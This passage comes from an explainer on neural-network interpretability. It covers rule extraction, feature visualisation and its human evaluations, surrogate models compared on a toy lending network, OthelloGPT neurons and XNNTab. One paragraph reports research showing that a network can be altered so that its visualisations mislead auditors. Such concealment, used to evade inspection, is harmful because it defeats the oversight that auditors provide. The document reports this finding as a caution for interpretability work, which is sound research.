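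1. Run every training image through the network and measure how strongly each channel responds.
2. Convert each response to 1 or 0, depending on whether it exceeds a threshold for that channel.
3. Fit rules to these ones and zeros with an algorithm that learns general rules and their exceptions.
4. Name each channel in the rules by comparing the parts of images it responds to with objects that people have outlined and labelled.

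Before the last step, a rule might be "IF channel 54 is active AND channel 3 is not, THEN kitchen", and afterwards "IF there is a bed AND a pillow AND no sink, THEN bedroom". The names are only the best available matches, and in Mu and Andreas's tests single concepts matched units poorly. A reader may therefore understand the bedroom rule and still misjudge when it applies.

Converting responses to ones and zeros discards information, since a faint response just above the threshold counts as much as a strong one. One remedy is to train the network so that few channels respond to each kind of image and their responses are close to all or nothing. Elite BackProp, which trains networks this way, often makes the rule sets more than 60% smaller without reducing accuracy, according to Sawant and Krejčí. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic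 Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, assign particular channels to each kind of image during training. Compared with earlier methods, this made the rule sets 53% smaller on average and raised their accuracy by 9%, to 3% below that of the original type of network.

This approach requires retraining, so the rules describe a new network. If the lender has already used a network to refuse people, rules from a sparser replacement don't explain those refusals. The rules can also become part of the model. *Symbolic rule extraction from attention guided sparse representations in vision transformers* applies the idea to a newer type of image network and uses the rules to make the final decision, with accuracy 5.14% better than the standard network's. The rules then describe the final decision step exactly, but they don't explain how the network decides whether a "bed" is present.

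## Visualising what a neuron responds to

Rules built from channels don't explain how a network decides that a photograph contains a "bed". To find out what the channel behind that word responds to, an engineer can use feature visualisation. The usual method, activation maximisation, has five steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Choose a unit and start from an image of random noise.
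3. Calculate how the unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the activation stops rising.

Training uses the same kind of calculation but changes the weights and keeps the images fixed. To visualise a channel, the program usually raises the channel's average activation over all positions in the image. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran at least 2,500 rounds of steps 3 and 4, which took between 2 and 90 minutes per batch of images on a graphics card.

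Most versions also penalise unnatural images. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the program looks for the image x with the highest value of

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is the penalty, called a regulariser, and λ is its strength.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with 0 as mid-grey, and the unit's activation is the right pixel minus the left one. Without a penalty, brightening the right pixel or darkening the left one always raises the activation, so the search for the best image never ends. If we subtract a penalty λR from the activation, where R is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ is 0.5, the best image has a right pixel of 1 and a left pixel of −1.

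*SALVE* (2025) penalises both the squared pixel values and the total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 1, −1, 1, −1 has the same sum of squares as 1, 1, −1, −1, but its total variation is 6 instead of 2. The total variation penalty therefore favours smooth patches over fine stripes.

### Why unregularised images look like noise

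A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by 1% of its range raises the activation by 0.0001. Nobody would notice the change in a single pixel, but all the changes together raise the activation by 15. Plain activation maximisation finds patterns made of many such small changes, which look like static.

Researchers have spent years suppressing these patterns. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularisers because earlier images were hard to recognise. *Feature Visualization* (2017) popularised the method by showing pictures of every channel in GoogLeNet. Most experiments with people have tested pictures made the same way.

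One remedy is to shift or rotate the image slightly at random before each step. If stripes are one pixel wide, a shift of one pixel puts the bright stripes where the dark ones were, so the pattern no longer activates the neuron, whereas a picture of an eye still does.

Another remedy limits fine detail directly. Any image is a sum of waves, and the high-frequency ones carry the fine detail. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) describes a method called MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave at its value in a typical photograph, so the program can change only how the waves line up.

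A program can also search the outputs of an image generator trained on photographs for images that strongly activate the neuron. These images look realistic, but as Görgün and colleagues point out, a viewer can't tell which parts come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

Other regularisers have a milder version of this problem. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed regularisers may add their own biases. If a researcher adjusts the settings until the pictures make sense, the pictures partly reflect what the researcher expected to see. Researchers can't avoid this by using one standard setting, because Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings tuned for GoogLeNet did not suit other networks, and that the best setting could differ between two units in the same layer.

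The remedies also come from work on everyday photographs. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, tried activation maximisation on medical images and concluded that the simple version was not enough. A network's accuracy could rise while the pictures generated from it became harder to interpret.

### Matching the statistics of real images

VITAL instead searches for an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real images. For an output unit such as "dog", the real images are photographs of dogs. For a hidden unit, they are patches from the photographs that activate it most.

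Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 5, 0 and 1 at four positions in a real photograph, and 4, 6, 5 and 3 in the generated image. VITAL sorts both lists and pairs the values by rank, so 3 goes with 0, 4 with 0, 5 with 1, and 6 with 5. The average squared difference is (9 + 16 + 16 + 1) / 4 = 10.5, and VITAL changes the pixels to reduce it. Reducing the difference allows one strong response but weakens the other three. This discourages pictures that repeat the same eye or patch of fur everywhere, a common fault of older methods.

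Real photographs also contain things that are irrelevant to the unit. Animals often stand on grass, so channels that respond to grass are active in many photographs of animal faces. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit.

Görgün and colleagues made pictures for the output units of ResNet-50 and checked whether the network assigned each picture to the right class. They also tried CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text.

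| Images | Classified correctly by ResNet-50 | Classified correctly by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Method from *Feature Visualization* | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

The low scores in the middle rows are odd, since those methods are designed to raise the activation of the right class. Görgün and colleagues think the pictures contain irrelevant features that also activate other classes.

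In one study, 58 people rated how well pictures matched a class name or, for hidden units, a set of real image patches. They gave VITAL's pictures high ratings about ten times as often as those from the other methods. When participants described the pictures in their own words, their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were also closer to the right class.

These results show that VITAL's pictures are easier to recognise. They are weaker evidence on whether the pictures help someone predict what a unit will do, because no participant had to make such a prediction. The test on hidden units also gave VITAL an advantage, because VITAL builds its pictures from the kind of patches that participants compared them with.

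### Synthetic pictures against photographs

The simplest alternative to a synthetic picture is to show the photographs that activate a unit most. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compares the two on GoogLeNet. In the main version of the test, participants saw nine images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They were then asked which of two new photographs activates the channel more, so guessing would score 50%.

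| Participants | Images shown | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | 9 strong, 9 weak | 92% | 82% |
| 23 experts and lay people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 91% | 72% |
| 23 experts and lay people | 1 strong | 73% | 64% |

The ten experts scored close to 50% without images to guide them, so the synthetic images were useful, but photographs were better. The experts were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

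The 23 participants were 10 experts, who knew about image networks, and 13 lay people. Borowski and colleagues had expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.44). Both groups did better with photographs. With so few participants, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Still, the task mainly requires noticing what several images have in common, and knowing how a network works may not help much with that.

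Borowski and colleagues found that channels picked for their clarity had only a small, non-significant advantage over channels picked at random. The comparison matters because critics have suspected that published visualisations come from unusually clear units.

The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the two images to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues argue that the test should use real images because people want to understand how a network handles them. This argument is fair if the goal is to predict a unit's activation, but less convincing if the goal is to learn which part of a photograph matters.

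A later paper, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), found a different flaw in the test. It replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which show almost nothing about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a newer type of network called a vision transformer. They could use the weakly activating images to rule out one of the two answers without knowing what the unit responds to.

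A score of 80% may therefore reflect less understanding than it suggests. The flaw probably doesn't explain the advantage of photographs, though. When people saw just one strongly activating image, and so had no weak images to use for elimination, they still did better with photographs, by 73% to 64%.

### Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

One argument for synthetic pictures is that photographs don't separate things that occur together. A unit that responds to feathers will be active for photographs of birds, which also contain beaks, claws and sky. A synthetic picture should contain only the feathers, which should help people see which part of a photograph activates the unit.

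*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with 323 people recruited online. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

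| Images shown as a guide | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures | 68% |
| Photographs, photographs mixed with synthetic pictures, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic pictures were no more helpful than the alternatives, even on the task where they should have had an advantage, and combining them with photographs did not help either. People scored 60% without any guide, which shows that they can often find the important part just by looking at the photograph. A simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered scored 63%.

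Carelessness among participants doesn't explain the low scores, since the two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. The squares were imprecise, however, because they were all the same size and could cover too much or too little of the feature that mattered.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

The comparison of nine networks by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel is the largest experiment of this kind, with more than 130,000 answers about 767 units. Participants chose between two photographs, as in Borowski's experiments. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although some were much larger or were trained on 400 million images. Photographs were more helpful as explanations than synthetic pictures for every network where the researchers tested both. They didn't make synthetic pictures for vision transformers, because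 the usual method gave incoherent images.

In the standard version of the task, one photograph is among those that activate the unit most and the other is among those that activate it least. For two networks, the researchers made the choice slightly harder by using less extreme photographs. The strongly activating photograph still activated the unit more than about 99% of the others did, but accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic pictures and dropped sharply with photographs.

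In the earlier measurements on ResNet-50, the most strongly activating images accounted for little of a channel's total effect. Someone who has studied a unit's feature visualisation may therefore recognise the few images that activate the unit most but still be unable to predict its activation on ordinary ones.

With synthetic pictures, people's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones for at most two of the networks, compared with almost all of them when people saw photographs.

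### Pictures unrelated to normal behaviour

A picture can completely misrepresent what a unit does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a few units to GoogLeNet, including one that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy. After this change, a unit that responded to feathers still does so in photographs but responds to something else in synthetic images, so activation maximisation produces a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, another trick made the pictures for all 512 units of a layer look nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

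A company could use such a trick to hide something from an inspector, so Geirhos and colleagues advise against relying on these pictures to audit somebody else's network. Most engineers study networks that nobody has tampered with, so another test is more relevant to them.

If a visualisation of the class "cat" shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, both should activate similar units in the layers before the output. Geirhos and colleagues measured this in an ordinary GoogLeNet. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations produced by a class's visualisation were no more similar to those produced by photographs of that class than the activations from photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

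VITAL may do better on this test because it makes activations in earlier layers resemble those of real images. In the second-to-last layer of one network, its pictures of five dog breeds fell among photographs of the right breed, while those made with the method from *Feature Visualization* clustered together far from any photograph. But this result covers only one layer near the output, where even pictures made with the older method did better in the test on GoogLeNet.

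Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Knowing which images activate a unit most and least, and both activations, doesn't guarantee that someone can predict its activation on any other image better than by guessing halfway between the two, unless they also know a great deal about the unit. It doesn't even guarantee that they can tell which of the two activations it will be closer to. Pictures can still be useful without such a guarantee, as the scores well above chance in Borowski's experiments show. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using pictures to form ideas about a unit and other methods to confirm them.

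### What a picture leaves out

Suppose an engineer suspects that a classifier uses snow to tell wolves from huskies. Activation maximisation produces a picture of snow and trees for one unit, but at least two kinds of unit would produce this picture. In the table, "snow" and "trees" are each 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| Photograph | Unit A: max(0, snow + trees − 1) | Unit B: 0.5 × snow + 0.5 × trees |
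|---|---|---|
| Snow and trees | 1 | 1 |
| Snow only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trees only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Unit A responds only to snow and trees together, while unit B responds to either. Feature visualisation produces the same picture for both units, but the difference matters to the engineer because a husky on an open snowfield would activate only unit B.

The picture also doesn't show how high unit B's activation must be for the next layer to react. If the threshold is 0.6, the unit in effect requires both snow and trees, whereas at 0.4 either one is enough. The engineer can settle these questions by running the network on photographs of snow without trees and of trees without snow.

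A picture of what activates a unit also can't show what suppresses it. For the scene-recognition unit described as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", the program might draw brown or green water. A viewer could easily conclude that the colour doesn't matter, when blue turns the unit off.

Running feature visualisation in reverse, to lower a neuron's activation, can reveal what suppresses the neuron. The method then has to use the neuron's weighted sum before the activation function, because this function turns every negative sum into zero. Borowski and colleagues included such weakly activating images in their study, and three participants said that these images had played an important part in their decisions.

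A unit with a clear visualisation can still hardly affect the output, because later layers may give it little weight. Switching the unit off shows which predictions change without it. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), Ji, Hu and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 unit that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Accuracy fell mostly for cats and related animals, which is good evidence that the network uses the unit to recognise them.

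### Units that respond to several unrelated things

A single picture can be especially misleading for a unit like the one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars. The search may settle on cats and never show the cars. The usual remedy is to generate several pictures at once and add a penalty for similarity between them:

total activation of the pictures − λ × similarity between the pictures

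If λ is too small, all the pictures may show cats. If it is too large, the pictures differ but activate the unit less strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore used the largest λ for which the pictures still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph.

Photographs can show the same variety. One can sort many strongly activating photographs into groups of similar ones and show examples from each group, since the top few may all be of cats.

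Another approach is to visualise sparse autoencoder features instead of single units. Researchers hope that each of these features will represent only one thing. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) did this for an image generator, which creates an image in a series of steps. For one feature, the method produced clear human figures at two of the three steps tested, but only plain images at the third. The photographs and artworks that activated this feature also contained people.

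Colin and colleagues tested whether people could predict where such features are active in six vision transformers. Participants saw a synthetic picture and nine photographs with the active regions marked, then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the typical score was between 71 and 86, depending on the network. People can therefore learn a good deal about where these features are active, but since everyone saw both kinds of image, the experiment doesn't show how much the synthetic pictures contributed.

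In a second task, participants described features in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network with the lowest score on the clicking task, so someone who feels sure what a feature means may still be wrong.

### When to add photographs and a verified label

Photographs should nearly always accompany synthetic pictures. If there is room for only one kind of image, photographs are the better choice because they take less work to produce and have helped people more in most tests. Photographs that activate the neuron weakly are also worth including. A synthetic picture is most useful when the photographs share several features, such as feathers and sky, and the viewer wants a guess at which one matters. That guess needs checking, given the results with covered images.

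A verbal label is necessary for using the unit in a rule, such as the one for bedrooms, or for reporting its meaning to people who won't see the images. A label is also easier to test than a picture because it gives a definite prediction that images fitting the label will activate the unit.

The method from Ji and colleagues tests this prediction in three stages:

1. **Select.** Run the network on a large set of photographs. Keep only units with a clear preference, meaning that the 99th percentile of their activation is more than ten times the median. For each of these units, take the 20 photographs that activate it most.
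2. **Hypothesise.** Cut out the most active region of each photograph and sort the regions into groups of similar ones. Use CLIP to find the two labels from a fixed list that best match each group.
3. **Verify.** Have an image generator produce new images from each label, and run the network on them. Count how many activate the unit more than 99% of the original photographs did.

The last stage produces an activation rate. For one unit in ResNet-18, the first two stages suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", and someone who saw only the photographs could have chosen either. The activation rates were 26% for the beards and 98% for the coat, so the method kept the coat and rejected the beards.

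The grouping in the second stage makes the method suitable for units that respond to several things. A unit that responds to both cats and cars could receive a label for each, and each label would have to pass its own test.

On ResNet-50, labels from this method had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. The comparison favours this method because Ji and colleagues discard labels with low rates before calculating the average. Without the verification stage, the average was 73%, so about half of the improvement came from discarding labels that failed. This helps someone who needs a few reliable labels, but it leaves many units unlabelled, which is a problem for someone who wants to describe the whole network.

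The test also depends on the image generator. On a network trained on satellite images, the average rate fell to 75%, partly because the generated images didn't look much like real satellite images. A low rate in a specialised field may therefore mean that the generator produced poor images of what the label describes.

A high activation rate shows that images fitting the label activate the unit, but not that other images leave it inactive. If a unit responds to every kind of curly texture, the label "curly dense coat" could still score 98%, and so might "poodle". In this respect, the activation rate is like the precision of a rule, which can be high even if the rule covers few cases.

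An engineer should want both figures for a label, just as the lender's auditors would for a rule. To get the second, the engineer can take real photographs that activate the unit at levels from moderate to strong, and ask someone who doesn't know the activations whether the label fits each one. If many of the moderately activating photographs show wool carpets, the label is too narrow.

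## Comparing the forms on the same network

Once the explainee's task has narrowed the choice to two or three forms, the lender can fit each to the same network and compare their fidelity at equal size. Feature visualisation can't be compared this way because it produces pictures rather than predictions.

### A network with 16 possible inputs

Suppose a small network uses only four yes-or-no facts about an applicant:

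- A: at most two missed payments
- B: at least a year in the job
- C: a guarantor
- D: an income above 30,000

The network approves the applicant if "(A and B) or (C and D)" is true. These are the two approval rules for which a tree had to repeat a branch. The four facts have 16 possible combinations, few enough to check every one, and the network approves 7 of them.

Mairhöfer and colleagues count each test in a tree, each condition in a rule and each weight in a linear model as one component, to put the forms on one scale. The table shows how many of the 16 combinations the best surrogate of each form gets right. The linear model approves an applicant when the weighted sum reaches a threshold.

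| Components | Rules | Decision tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 (one rule) | 13 (depth 2, three leaves) | 13 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 (two rules) | 15 (depth 3, five leaves) | 15 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 (depth 4, seven leaves) | – |

With two or three components, every form matches the network on at most 13 of the 16 cases, because the surrogate has to leave out at least one of the four facts. Suppose it leaves out D. If an applicant has a guarantor but not both A and B, the network's decision depends only on D. The surrogate gives the same answer whether or not D holds, so it makes three errors: one when A holds without B, one when B holds without A, and one when neither holds. The same argument works for each of the other facts.

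The forms begin to differ in accuracy at four components, where two rules reproduce the network exactly but the five-leaf tree does not. The tree tests A first, then only B if A holds, or C and D if A fails. It therefore refuses someone with few missed payments, a new job, a guarantor and a good income, whom the network approves. Correcting this error requires repeating the tests on C and D, which brings the tree to six tests and seven leaves.

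The best linear model is

score = 2A + 2B + C + D

with approval at 4 or more, where each letter is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. Anyone with both A and B scores at least 4. Someone with just one of them reaches 4 only with both C and D, which is also correct. The model's single error is the applicant who has C and D but neither A nor B. This applicant scores 2, so the model refuses, while the network approves.

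No other weights can do better. Call the weights a, b, c and d and the threshold t. A perfect linear model would have to satisfy all four of these conditions:

| Facts that are true | Network's decision | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only | Approve | a + b ≥ t |
| C and D only | Approve | c + d ≥ t |
| A and C only | Refuse | a + c < t |
| B and D only | Refuse | b + d < t |

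Adding the first two conditions gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2t. Adding the last two gives a + b + c + d < 2t. These can't both be true, so every linear model gets at least one of the 16 combinations wrong.

### What the ranking depends on

The five-leaf tree and the linear model both score 15 out of 16, but each gets a different combination of inputs wrong. If 10% of the lender's real applicants have the combination the tree gets wrong, and 1% have the one the linear model gets wrong, fidelity is 90% for the tree and 99% for the linear model. The lender should therefore compare the forms on real applications, even when it could list every possible input.

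The ranking also depends on how one measures size. Someone who works through the two rules in order, and abandons a rule as soon as one condition fails, makes the same checks as someone who follows the seven-leaf tree. If all the combinations are equally common, both need about 2.6 checks per applicant. The rules are shorter only for someone reading the whole explanation.

A different network can reverse the order. If the network approves anyone with at least three of the four facts, a linear model with four equal weights is exact, while a tree needs nine tests and a set of approval rules needs 12 conditions. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives a similar example with numerical inputs. To separate the cases on either side of the line y = x, a tree has to break the line into many if-then rules. According to the paper, these are as informative to a human as a neural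 network's weights. If a lender's network approved everyone whose income exceeded their debt, a linear model could describe it exactly with two weights, but a tree would have this same problem.

The network's depth also affects the fidelity of surrogates. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* fitted local surrogates to increasingly deep networks. The fidelity of linear surrogates fell most steeply, and ordinary trees levelled off or got worse once the network had two or three layers. A lender that replaces its network with a deeper one should therefore repeat the comparison, even if the inputs stay the same.

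The lender cannot check every possible input to a larger network. Twenty yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, and numerical inputs have far more. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), even deciding whether one tree matches a collection of trees on every input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. In practice, the lender will have to measure every form on the same sample of new applications.

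Keeping the sizes equal can be difficult. Mairhöfer and colleagues held most of their trees and rules to roughly nine components, but in some simulations their linear models typically had as many as 77. They recommend trying surrogates with different structures and choosing the simplest stable one whose results aren't meaningfully worse than the others'. Recording fidelity at several sizes, as in the table above, helps because forms with equal fidelity at two components may differ at four.

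### Trees, weights and rules on the same hidden units

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared the forms on units inside OthelloGPT, a network with the same general design as a language model and 25 million adjustable numbers. It predicts which moves are legal next in the board game Othello from the moves played so far, and it is right more than 99% of the time. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. The trapped pieces then change colour.

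The researchers used the same 320 yes-or-no inputs for every unit. Five inputs for each of the 64 squares record whether it is empty, holds the current player's piece, holds the opponent's piece, was the last square played, or has just changed colour. They fitted trees of depth 4 to positions from 6,000 games and compared them with the lasso and RIPPER. The lasso predicted a unit's activation from a weighted sum of the inputs. RIPPER, an older algorithm that learns conditions joined by "and", predicted only whether the unit was "on", meaning its activation was above a tenth of its maximum.

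Trees had a higher R² than the lasso and were better than RIPPER at predicting which units were on. In layer 5, the sixth of eight, the trees had an R² above 0.7 for 913 of 2,048 units (45%).

The tree's higher score than the lasso's is some evidence for trees as a form. Any tree can be rewritten as rules, so RIPPER's lower score must come from its algorithm or settings rather than from the rule form. It is also unclear whether the surrogates were the same size. A tree of depth 4 can have up to 15 tests, but Singh and colleagues don't report how many weights the lasso kept or how many conditions RIPPER used.

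The researchers also checked whether the surrogates relied on the right inputs, which high fidelity doesn't guarantee. They used each unit's incoming weights to identify the facts about the board that feed most strongly into it, then checked which of those facts the surrogate used. If the weights point to ten facts and a tree uses six of them plus two others, the tree has found 60% of the right facts, and the two lists share 6 of the 12 facts that appear on either one. Trees scored highest on both measures.

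### Turning the trees into rules and testing them

A tree that predicts activations has a number at each leaf, so Singh and colleagues had to decide which leaves count as "on". They used a standard method that picks the cut-off with the least variation within the two resulting groups. If the leaves predicted activations of 0.1, 0.2, 1.8 and 2.1, the cut-off would fall between 0.2 and 1.8. The unit's description joins the conditions along each path to an "on" leaf with AND, then joins the paths with OR.

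The raw paths are awkward to read. A path might include the conditions that a square isn't empty and doesn't hold the opponent's piece, which the researchers shorten to "the square is mine". A reader can then search the shortened descriptions for a pattern such as "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", a diagonal that makes C0 a legal move, and get a list of the units that should respond to it.

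To test whether the trees capture what the units do for the network, the researchers replaced the well-described units across whole layers with the outputs of the trees that described them. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same units, or fixing each at its average activation, made its predictions much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6, which shows that the network relies on them.

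In a second test, Singh and colleagues checked whether a unit matters for the particular pattern in its description. For each of the 60 squares where a player can move, they chose two patterns that make the move legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off the units whose descriptions matched the first pattern, then measured how much the network's probability for the move fell in positions with only the first pattern and in positions with only the second.

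| Effect on the move's probability | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of positions | 9.4% of positions |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of positions | 1.5% of positions |

The descriptions therefore pick out units that matter more for the stated pattern than for another one. Without the 12 squares around the centre, the last row becomes 7.7% against 0.76%, a tenfold difference. But the researchers left those squares out after seeing weak results there, so the figures for all 60 squares are safer to use. In most positions with the first pattern, the probability stayed above a tenth of its original value, so the network must have other ways of recognising the same move.

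### The units that trees did not explain

For more than half of the units in layer 5, the tree's R² was below 0.7, and even a tree with an R² of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained. Some of these units may depend on five or more conditions at once, which is too many for one path in a tree of depth 4. Others may be interpretable only as part of a group.

Some neurons may respond to facts that were missing from the inputs. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found "clock neurons", whose activation depends more on the move number than on which moves the players made. The move number was not among the 320 inputs. A surrogate could calculate it by counting the empty squares, but a tree of depth 4 can test only four squares on any path. A linear model could count them, but it would need 64 equal weights, so it would not be very sparse.

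*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) examined whether trees or their inputs were at fault. It used a smaller board, about 700 inputs, and sparse features instead of single units. For each feature, Zhang compared one tree with a forest of 100 trees. Both did well on about 70% of the features. Only the forest did well on 8% to 13%, depending on how Zhang had obtained the features, and neither did well on 13% to 20%. Zhang concludes that missing inputs are a bigger problem than the simplicity of a single tree. This is plausible, but a forest shares some of a tree's weaknesses, including its difficulty with gradual influence, so a weighted sum might have suited some of the unexplained features.

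Singh and colleagues probably helped the trees by labelling each piece in the inputs as "mine" or "theirs", which is also how the network represents the board. With black and white labels, a tree would have had to test whose turn it was and then repeat its branches for each colour.

The choice of game also favoured rules and trees. According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, 1,036 patterns of pieces can make a move legal, and each is a conjunction. The network's whole task is therefore a long list of rules joined by OR, so we would expect a network trained on it to develop units that behave like rules. Zhang likewise attributes the high scores of trees to Othello's rule-based nature. However, in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) proposed and then disproved a theory of how the network works out which pieces change colour, and took the failure as mild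 evidence against the idea that single units carry out readable rules.

Decision trees are therefore a sensible first choice for units in a network that has learned a task with explicit rules. The Othello results provide little evidence about which form will best fit a unit that responds to fur or to rising debt.

### Combining the forms

If a network mixes gradual influence with conjunctions, the lender can combine two forms. RuleFit, one of the methods that Mairhöfer and colleagues tested, grows many trees and treats every path as a possible rule. It codes each rule as 1 when its conditions hold and 0 otherwise, adds the original inputs, and uses the lasso to keep only a few terms. For the network with 16 possible inputs, such a model could be

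score = (A and B) + (C and D)

with approval at 1 or more. This weighted sum is exact because its terms are now conjunctions.

Another combination puts a weighted sum in each leaf of a tree, as SLIM does. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) used this form for local explanations and compared it with LIME's single weighted sum and with an ordinary tree. Both kinds of tree were more faithful than LIME. But when the output was a label, the trees with weighted sums could have a depth of 4, so they could contain up to 16 sums.

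Rules can also be combined with the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes hybrid models in which rules classify the cases they cover and a black box classifies the rest. The rule "IF A AND B, THEN approve" could classify 4 of the 16 combinations without error and leave 12 to the network. The reader would then have a complete explanation for those 4 combinations and none for the other 12.

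XNNTab, from Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, builds a combination of weights and rules into the network. For the Adult data on income, it works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network whose last hidden layer has 32 units.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to represent those 32 activations with 64 features.
3. Retrain the output layer to use the autoencoder's version of the activations, and merge the two sets of weights, so that the score for each output is a weighted sum of the 64 features.
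4. For each feature, collect the people who activate it most strongly. Find a rule that covers as many of them as possible and nobody else in the data.

The weighted sum is part of the model, so it describes the last step of every prediction exactly. The rules are surrogates for the features, so they can be wrong or incomplete.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that XNNTab reached 85.0% accuracy on the Adult dataset, the same as an ordinary network. Logistic regression reached 81.5% and a plain decision tree 85.1%. The combined form was therefore no more accurate than the tree here, although the tree could be up to 20 levels deep and may have been too large to read.

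The fuller paper compares the models on seven data sets, five of which are in the table. Scores are F1, averaged over the possible outputs, so rare outputs count as much as common ones.

| Data | XNNTab | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Active features per decision | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.795 | 0.787 | 0.782 | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Credit records | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.701 | 19 | 2.9 |
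| Spam | 0.948 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Forest types | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.476 | 115 | 2.2 |
| Hand gestures | 0.634 | 0.448 | 0.224 | 32 | 2.8 |

Logistic regression did as well as XNNTab on the credit records, which are closest to the lender's case, and it needs no rules. The argument for XNNTab is much stronger on the gesture data, where both simpler models did badly.

Each rule has only two or three conditions and is simple to understand, as Elhadri and colleagues say. But a decision on the Adult data involves nearly 30 active features, so the reader has to follow more than 60 conditions as well as the weights. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that having so many active features limits interpretability. The spam model is much easier to read, with about ten conditions per decision, because its last hidden layer has only five units.

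Even a reader with time to read 60 conditions couldn't reproduce the prediction from the rules, because the weighted sum multiplies each weight by the feature's activation, and a rule shows only that the activation is high. If a feature's weight is 0.5, an activation of 2 adds 1 to one person's score and an activation of 4 adds 2 to another's, but the same rule may describe both people.

The rules also miss many of the people they are meant to describe. One Adult feature is strongly active for 15,294 people, and the rule "not married AND less than a certain level of education AND capital gains of at most 8,028" covers 76% of them. For another feature, the rule "female AND aged 18 or under AND working at most 24 hours a week" covers only 24% of the people for whom that feature is strongly active.

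Some features have no rule, although the model still uses them. The earlier paper by Elhadri and colleagues lists rules for 33 of the 64 features on Adult, and nine of those are the same rule, "capital gains above 70,654.5". Most of the other rules require the person to be unmarried, be very young or have large capital gains. A married 40-year-old with no capital gains meets none of the 33, even though at least 23 features are active in every decision. An explanation for such a person should include a line for the total contribution of the features whose rules don't apply, like the "everything else" line for a short list of weights, and that would be its only line.

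## Matching the size of the explanation to the explainee's expertise

After comparing the forms, the lender knows how much fidelity each extra weight, leaf or condition adds. It still has to decide how much of the explanation to show each reader. The usual advice is to show experts more and lay people less. Researchers have measured fairly well how much a larger explanation slows readers down, but have hardly tested whether it slows experts down less.

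### What an expert is expert in

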